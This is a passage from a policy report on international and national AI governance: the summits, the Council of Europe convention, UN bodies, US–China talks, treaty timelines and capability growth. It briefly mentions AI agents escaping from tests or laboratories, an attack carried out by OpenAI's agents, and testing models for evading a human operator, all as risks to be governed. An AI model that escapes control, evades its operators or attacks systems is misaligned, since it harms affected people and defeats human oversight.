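This history supports using the two years in Geneva and preparing to leave if the result is weak. Supporters would lose time, and armies might come to rely on the weapons meanwhile. But supporters would also have a more complete draft to take elsewhere, as the sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty did. The possibility of a separate treaty may make the main powers more flexible, since they would have no say in its text.

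That threat depends on how many governments would leave. The 163 votes in New York show support for negotiations, but they do not commit governments to joining a treaty that Washington and Moscow reject. Brazil told the September meeting that the CCW offered the best path but that the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed".

Article 8 of the CCW also offers a partial way around the consensus rule. Panama suggested in September that governments look at this article, which lets a majority of parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough, since a majority of the 128 parties is 65. But the conference would adopt a protocol the same way governments adopted the original convention, by consensus. Supporters could start negotiations without Russia's agreement, but would probably still need it to adopt a protocol.

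## General AI safety rules at the UN, the Council of Europe and the AI summits

Supporters of international rules on civilian AI have no existing treaty to build on, unlike the CCW's parties, who can add a protocol on a new weapon. Since 2023, governments have held a series of AI summits, written a convention at the Council of Europe, and set up two new bodies at the United Nations. By December 2026, none of these had placed a binding duty on a frontier developer.

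### How the AI summits moved away from safety

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, although he was in no hurry to legislate at home. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes this warning alongside the declaration's praise for AI's opportunities. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that those who had opposed inviting China were wrong.

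The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and modeled on the UN's climate panel. Separately, a group of governments that Sunak called "like-minded", which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to cooperate on testing models before release. This practical agreement had fewer members than the text that everyone signed, which required little of its signatories.

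At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits set in those frameworks. These promises may be the summits' most useful result, because California, New York and Illinois later required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. The summit was only partly responsible for this, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023.

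France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said it refused because the text offered too little on global governance and national security. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US institute dropped "safety" from its name that June.

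The United States rejoined the signatories in New Delhi in February 2026, when it and China endorsed a declaration that Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as non-binding. The full text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not contain the word "safety". Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures", and mentions a voluntary library of testing tools. The other six sections cover access to AI, economic growth, science, social programmes, training and energy.

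| Summit | Main text | Who endorsed it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Risks of the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration; company commitments | 10 countries and the EU; 16 companies | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Access, work and the environment |
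| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Access, development and investment |

The total of 91 countries endorsing the New Delhi Declaration comes from The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) and includes three that joined after the summit. Companies also made promises in New Delhi. The first concerned evidence about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), whereas in Seoul companies had promised to hold back models that were too dangerous.

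Schattschneider's idea that new participants change a conflict partly explains the shift. Britain invited a small group and chose the subject. Most of the governments that joined later host no frontier developer, and they reasonably cared more about access to AI than about how American companies test it. The host also sets the agenda, and France and India both wanted investment. The change of government in Washington mattered too, because the Trump administration would probably have refused a declaration like Bletchley's. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. But by the New Delhi meeting, Bengio's panel had published two full reports on those hazards, and the meeting's declaration made no commitments in response.

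### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, took a more formal approach. From 2022, its members negotiated a treaty on AI with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September. It requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. It also requires each government to consider banning uses that it judges incompatible with these values.

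The negotiators' hardest dispute was over private companies. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and others, wanted the duties to cover only public bodies, with each country deciding whether to extend them to companies. The EU wanted companies included. Under the compromise, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and duties or by taking other appropriate measures.

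In the declarations so far, collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*, Norway says it will apply the duties to companies, the EU says it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". A government that chose Ukraine's option could rely on voluntary codes and argue that it had complied.

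The convention also has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that escaped from a test might fall under that exception, but the convention would then place a duty to act on a government, not directly on the developer.

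Even these mild rules are not yet binding. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months. As of late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May.

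The EU counts towards the five ratifications the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because it is not a member itself. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately. Unless one does, the three must come from the Council's other 19 members, of which 15 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If three of them and Japan all ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, almost three years after its adoption.

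Governments signed quickly because signing requires little of them. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments can take credit for supporting it without changing their laws. In the meantime, they must not act to defeat its purpose, but the text is so flexible that they are unlikely to do so by accident.

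Signature, ratification and domestic law are separate veto points, usually in different hands:

- **Signature** normally needs only the government of the day. The Biden administration signed for the United States in September 2024, four months before it left office.
- **Ratification** usually involves a legislature. A US president who submitted the convention as a treaty would need two thirds of the senators voting, a higher bar than the 60 votes that have stopped ordinary AI bills. In Europe, European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. Britain's government decides when to put a treaty before Parliament, just as it decides when to introduce a bill.
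- **Domestic law** determines what companies must actually do, and a legislature can change it after ratification. The EU ratified eight days after its negotiators had agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, which are among the rules through which it promised to carry out the convention.

A campaign that wins a signature has therefore passed the easiest of the three steps. Ratification would still have some value because it would start regular meetings of the convention's parties, who could interpret the text and monitor what each government does. *Portfolio* suggests that this prospect is one reason governments hesitate.

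### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

World leaders promised two UN bodies on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Both deal only with civilian AI.

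The Dialogue's mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation" and share lessons, to help AI serve the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. It cannot adopt rules. Its first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, 22 months after leaders promised it, and began with a presentation of the panel's first annual report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening session that "an experiment is being run on our own societies", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026).

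The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The main written outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, which no government had to accept. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first was that AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects, and the second was that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from it.

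Few governments would dispute either point, and neither suggests a rule for developers. But the Dialogue gives a voice to countries that other forums leave out. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while only seven countries took part in all of them. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity as chances for international cooperation shrink.

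The United States once led this work but came to oppose it under President Trump. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed.

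The United States could not block the panel in the General Assembly, but it had little need to, because the panel can only issue reports and the Dialogue is only a forum for discussion. A binding agreement on frontier models would achieve little without US participation.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

Some campaigners wanted the UN's members to go further. On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, three research and advocacy groups published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviours and uses, and to back the agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN.

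More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations initially signed the call. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though not the companies themselves. The call left governments to decide the red lines but suggested candidates, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

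With less than four weeks left, governments had not reached such an agreement. The deadline was never realistic, since it allowed 15 months and the Council of Europe's members had needed about two years to negotiate a convention that bans nothing. The proposed Manchester Compact would come eleven months after the deadline and would not be binding. The EU's bans on some uses of AI predate the call and apply only in its own market.

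A deadline can be useful even if governments miss it, because supporters can then ask what has happened. But the call did not name a venue. The Dialogue cannot negotiate, the summits had dropped the subject, and the Council of Europe had just finished its treaty. An agreement would have required a government to convene separate talks, as Canada did for landmines, and none did.

### The United States and China

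The United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries, can also negotiate directly instead of through these forums. Their talks began badly in Geneva in May 2024, when the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks and China sent diplomats who wanted Washington to lift its restrictions on chip exports. That November, however, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must remain in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

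Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

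During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments formally established the dialogue. They planned another exchange by November and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirms this in *Urgent* (2026). The American text uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the term does not mean that the two governments have agreed on anything specific to superintelligence in ControlAI's sense.

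Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent listed four aims for the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. This channel could matter quickly, since an agent that escapes from an American laboratory could attack computers in China, and Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate.

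Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In China's published account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is a broader and vaguer aim. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

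Bessent's wording also leaves the agreement's scope unclear. In the interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone that selects and attacks one vehicle without human approval would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Two months earlier in Geneva, American negotiators had helped remove a requirement that a person check each target.

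In remarks on civilian AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, which also reports his promise of "joint guardrails". The two positions are consistent if Trump accepts rules that Washington writes itself, perhaps in consultation with Beijing, but rejects rules from an international body. He has not said what the guardrails are.

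*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" as a way to make progress without a treaty. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably impossible for now. Under his proposal, each country would take precautions because they serve its own security, whatever the other does. The two would meet to exchange information that improves those precautions.

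The exchanges would cover tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading a human operator. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build those abilities. Sheehan proposes sharing only what helps safety far more than capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Where even that seems too risky, officials could discuss their general approach. American officials could also learn from China's system of compulsory registration and testing, though Sheehan does not want the United States to copy it.

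Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises, but experts who talk at length can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. Without such contact, each government may assume the other is ignoring safety and feel more pressure to race. He also insists that the United States should not trade chips for safety promises, since a government that takes precautions only as a concession will carry them out badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* supports the parallel approach.

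The proposal fits what both governments have already accepted, and it avoids the veto that either could use against a joint text. But it works only for precautions that each country would want anyway. Each may decline a precaution that would slow it down, such as delaying a powerful model for six months of tests, for fear that the other will get ahead. Binding agreements are meant to solve this problem. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and calls binding agreements a bonus.

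### Whether a few states are enough

Singer (2026), also at Carnegie, argues that a global conversation on AI needs the United States and China to "build the foundation for everyone else". One reason is that agreement becomes less likely as more governments have to accept a rule. Suppose each of them has a 60% chance of accepting a rule, each of the other 19 G20 members has a 95% chance, and all decide independently. The chance that the United States and China both accept is 36%, but the chance that all 21 members accept is only about 14%, less than half as high.

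The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is an encouraging precedent. After a committee of 18 nations had made little progress, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the ban in ten days that July. More than a hundred countries soon signed. But France and China saw it as a way for others to protect their lead, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

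The argument for including more states is that they will not accept or help enforce rules they had no part in making. Natorski notes that only a few states take part continuously in the main AI forums, which leaves many parts of the world without effective governance. Some excluded states also have real influence. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, and developers can train models in data centres in the Gulf. A country that dislikes an American–Chinese agreement could offer companies a place to avoid it.

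The number of states that must agree depends on the rule. The United States and China could largely handle testing of the most powerful models before release, because they control nearly all the developers. That will remain true only while training such models is too expensive for almost everyone else. Police and courts in every country would have to enforce a rule against misusing models that anyone can download, so a bilateral agreement would do little. Poorer countries can also fairly ask what they would get in return for giving up some uses of AI. China at least started to answer that question in July 2026, when it announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

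Ideally, the two governments would first agree on tests and incident alerts, then open the text to other governments and give them a right to propose changes. The first step would still not be easy, because these two governments' views are the furthest apart.

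## How long each route took, and what research on other fields shows

By early December 2026, companies had to comply with only two of the eleven sets of rules in the table below: California's SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Times for unfinished cases run to 5 December 2026.

| Case | First formal proposal | Main veto point met | Adopted | Main duties begin | Time to adoption | Time to obligation | Largest change in content |
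|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 then SB 53 | 7 February 2024 | Governor's veto | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Almost 20 months | Almost 23 months | Lost audits, shutdown and the duty of care |
| New York, RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | Governor's demand for changes | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 9.5 months | Almost 22 months | Lost audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models |
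| Illinois, SB 315 | 11 May 2026 | None that held it up | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits a year later | Almost 2 months | Almost 8 months; audits almost 20 | Added audits to the California model |
| Colorado, AI Act on discrimination | April 2024 | Lawsuit and pause in enforcement | 17 May 2024; replaced May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | About 1 month | Over 32 months | Lost the duty to prevent discrimination |
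| EU, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | France, Germany and Italy in the Council | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 37 months | 51 months | Gained safety duties missing from the first proposal |
| EU, high-risk uses | 21 April 2021 | Late standards | 21 May 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 37 months | 79 months | Start date moved by 16 months |
| Congress, override of state laws | May 2025 | Senate vote | Unfinished | Unfinished | Over 18 months so far | Unfinished | Shrank from most state AI rules to three areas |
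| Congress, FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | Committees | Unfinished | Unfinished | Over 4 months so far | Unfinished | Sponsor now proposes a floor |
| United Kingdom, frontier AI bill | July 2024 (promise only) | Ministers' control of the timetable | Unfinished | Unfinished | Over 28 months so far | Unfinished | Government has published no text |
| Autonomous weapons, CCW | November 2013 (talks only) | Consensus rule | Unfinished; text due by 2028 | Unfinished | Over 13 years so far | Unfinished | Lost rules on predictability and reliability |
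| Council of Europe convention | 2022 | Ratification | May 2024 | Unfinished | About 2 years | Over 4 years so far | Let governments choose how to cover companies |

The table omits the local votes on data centres, which regulate buildings, and the summit declarations, which bind nobody.

In California, for example, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 almost eight months after Wiener introduced it. He signed SB 53 twelve months after the veto, and its first requirements took effect three months later, about 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

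The measured delay depends heavily on the starting date. Illinois looks fastest partly because its count begins when Edly-Allen filed a text that borrowed heavily from California and New York. Counting from 2024, when a California bill first included a yearly audit, the audit will have taken about three and a half years to reach any developer. In Britain, the King's Speech contained a promise but no text, so on a strict reading the count has not begun and there is no delay to measure, as would be true of any government that never publishes a bill.

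### Four sources of delay

For the six sets of rules that legislatures adopted, the time divides as follows, to the nearest month.

| Rules | First proposal to first decision | Starting again | Adoption to original start date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| New York | 9 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Illinois | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Colorado | 1 | 0 | 21 | 11 |
| EU, general-purpose models | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
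| EU, high-risk uses | 37 | 0 | 26 | 16 |

**Starting again** delayed the California bill by a year, even though its supporters returned to the same legislature. California's law on children and chatbots also followed a veto by about eleven months, and Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill after a year. These gaps are similar because state legislatures work in yearly sessions. A new venue without a fixed calendar can be faster or slower. Governments signed the landmine ban 14 months after Canada invited them to leave the CCW.

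**Waiting for another venue to act first** is not in the second table because it mostly affects unfinished cases. British ministers first waited to see what the Trump administration wanted, and Burnham is now looking to a G20 summit in November 2027. At the UN, supporters of a weapons treaty had the votes to start talks in New York but kept referring the matter back to Geneva.

American states sometimes wait in the same way. USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* summarises a 2015 study by McCann, Shipan and Volden of how states respond to debates in Congress. States with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies became less likely to pass a reform when it was being discussed nationally. The researchers suggest that legislators may have hoped Congress would deal with the issue. Florida's House Speaker similarly wanted federal regulators to lead on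 AI, but lawmakers in California and New York did not wait.

Negotiated effective dates account for more than half the total time in New York and Illinois. Companies need time to prepare, and New York also had to set up a new office. But a later start is also an easy concession for a sponsor because it doesn't change any of the duties. California allowed only three months, and the largest developers had already published safety frameworks by then, so New York's year was probably longer than those companies needed.

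**Postponement after adoption** added 11 months in Colorado and 16 months for the EU's high-risk rules. Such delays are harder to predict than a negotiated date because they depend on whether opponents can reopen the law.

### Would the blocked venue have been faster?

None of these figures measures the delay caused by changing venue, because nobody knows how long the blocked venue would have taken. Signing SB 1047 would have saved California a year, but Newsom was unwilling to sign it, so his veto explains that delay better than the second attempt does.

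What the blocked venue did later sometimes helps show whether leaving it saved time. The CCW has never banned anti-personnel mines, so the governments that left for Ottawa almost certainly got a ban sooner. Congress has passed no frontier AI law in the 14 months since Newsom signed SB 53. However, leaving a venue can change what happens there. Once the governments keenest on a mine ban had one, they had less reason to press for it in the CCW. The state AI laws may have had the opposite effect, by giving companies a reason to want a federal law.

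Comparing proposals that changed venue with those that did not would also mislead, because a strict or unpopular proposal is more likely both to be blocked and to take a long time wherever it goes. Eleven cases are too few to separate the effect of the proposal from the effect of the move, but research on other fields can draw on many more.

### City smoking laws and state smoking laws

Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, asked whether city laws against smoking made state laws more or less likely. State politicians can learn from a successful city law that a rule is popular and workable, which makes a state law more likely (a snowball effect). A city law can also satisfy the people who most wanted a rule, so they stop pressing the state for one (a pressure valve effect).

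The study covered three types of law in all 50 states from 1975 to 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, on smoking in restaurants, and on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. For each year in which a state still lacked a law, Shipan and Volden calculated the share of its residents who lived in cities of at least 50,000 people with a similar local rule. They estimated how that share affected the state's chance of adopting the law that year. Their analysis used 2,256 observations and also accounted for lobbying, ideology, tobacco production and the share of adults who smoked.

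On average, city antismoking laws had no detectable effect on whether states passed their own, but this average combines opposite effects in different states. Where state legislators received no salary, the chance of a state law on smoking in restaurants in a given year fell from 4% with no local rules to almost zero when local rules covered half the population. Where legislators earned $70,000, the chance rose from less than 2% to more than 16%. Shipan and Volden argue that professional legislatures have the time, staff and ambition to learn from cities. In just over half the states, the stronger effect was the "pressure valve", in which local laws reduce the demand for a state law.

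Strong health lobbies also seemed to turn city laws into state laws. That result was less robust, because in separate analyses of the three types of law it was statistically significant only for laws on cigarette sales.

Congress has full-time members and large staffs, so the study gives some reason to expect state AI laws to make a federal law more likely. Shipan and Volden also expected ideas to reach the national level where active national interest groups build on local and state successes, and both AI companies and safety advocates are doing that. But the evidence is indirect, because Congress is a single legislature with its own veto points. Some effects of state AI laws also reach the whole country, while a city smoking ban protects people only in that city, so state AI laws may do more to relieve the pressure for a wider law. The study also set aside preemption, which dominates the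 federal debate on AI.

Its findings on how laws spread between states apply even less well to AI laws. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour that had a smoking law raised its odds of adopting one in any given year by 59%. The researchers found no such effect between states with similar ideologies. California, New York and Illinois share no borders, so geography would have been a poor guide to where the frontier AI laws spread next. But all three states had Democratic governors, and the same companies and advocates lobbied in each.

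Federal money had a clearer effect. After Congress threatened in 1992 to withhold grants from states that did not curb tobacco sales to minors, the odds that a state would limit sales outside original packs tripled. The Trump administration is trying to discourage state AI laws in a similar way, by attaching a condition to broadband funding.

### How long treaties take

A treaty takes time to negotiate, and then more time for enough governments to ratify it. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, collected data on the negotiation of 168 agreements. Guest (2023), in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, used those data and found that multilateral agreements since 1945 took an average of 2.9 years from first written proposal to signature. Security agreements proposed by a great power took an average of 3.2 years. Nuclear arms control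 agreements between Washington and Moscow took 3.4 years on average.

Guest combined these figures with two other groups of nuclear agreements to get a weighted average of 4.5 years. One of those groups, the inspection agreements that richer countries made under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, averaged 9.4 years, but that figure covers a longer period, from a country's entry into the treaty until its inspection agreement took effect. Without that group, the weighted average would be about 3.3 years.

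Guest then guessed that the United States and China would need about four years to agree on rules for training AI models, with a 90% range of two to eight. That period starts only once the public and policymakers are concerned enough about extreme risks to make drastic measures possible. Even then, Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at only about 40%, assuming advocates pushed hard for them. The estimate dates from 2023 and rests largely on judgement, but the historical averages behind it are a useful check on proposals such as the call for red lines, which allowed 15 months.

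The second wait is between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists when about 50 treaties took effect. For those not mainly about intellectual property, the average wait was 3.4 years and the median 1.9. The list misdates the mine ban by ten years and the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention by six months. Correcting both errors lowers the average to 2.9 years and the median to 1.8. The list covers only a selection of treaties, so these figures may not be typical of all treaties.

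The cybercrime convention is the closest precedent for the Council of Europe's AI convention because both have the same ratification threshold. The cybercrime convention took effect 31 months after it opened for signature. The AI convention will take almost exactly as long if it gets its missing ratifications this month, so its progress so far is not unusually slow.

A treaty can be in force while many countries have yet to join it. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured how long 30 European countries and the European Community each took to ratify 61 environmental treaties. The average was 4.2 years, with 2.5 for treaties on the atmosphere and 5.2 for those on pollution of rivers and seas. Countries tended to ratify sooner if their people worried more about climate change, and later if they worried more about their local drinking water. These patterns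 are weak evidence because Korula had opinion data for only 14 countries and the European Community, but they suggest that public concern about a local issue such as data centres need not speed up a treaty on AI.

The terms of an agreement also seem to affect how quickly states negotiate and join it. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that in a random sample, agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Governments may bargain harder over terms that will bind them indefinitely. Short agreements may also be more common on easy subjects, so adding an end date to a difficult treaty might not halve the time. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, found that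 from 1976 to 2020 states were slower to join disarmament treaties that imposed a high degree of obligation. A strict ban on autonomous weapons might also be slow to gain members, although the landmine ban took effect only 29 months after its separate process began.

Together, these studies suggest that a new AI treaty would take around five years from first proposal to entry into force. That is probably optimistic, because the averages leave out unfinished cases such as the talks on autonomous weapons. KEI's averages also left out a 2005 convention on choosing courts for commercial disputes, which was not yet in force and eventually took ten years to take effect.

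### Progress in AI over the same period

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Before then, the best score had risen by about 6 points a year.

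The best available model scored about 126 when Wiener introduced SB 1047 and about 155 when SB 53 took effect, a rise of 29 points, which is larger than the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. About 13 of those points came in the year between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise about 19 points during the EU's 16-month postponement and 56 points over the four years that Guest guessed for a US–China agreement, though nobody can be confident that the rate will stay constant that long.

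The comparison shows that rules end up applying to models quite different from those they were written for. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, for example, did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents seven months after the law took effect. Even a threshold of 10^26 operations can go out of date, because it covers more models as companies train larger ones, and because better methods may let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation.

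However, the index measures capability, and danger also depends on factors such as a model's safeguards, its access to other systems and the people using it. The scale has no natural zero, so a rise from 126 to 155 does not mean risk grew by 23%. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130.

The comparison also does not show that the delays caused harm or that earlier rules would have slowed progress. SB 1047 would have allowed companies to keep training more capable models if they took precautions. Some delay also gave lawmakers better evidence. For example, California's expert panel cited test results that did not exist when SB 1047 was vetoed. An earlier law would have needed updating sooner, but officials would also have had earlier reports from developers to guide the update.
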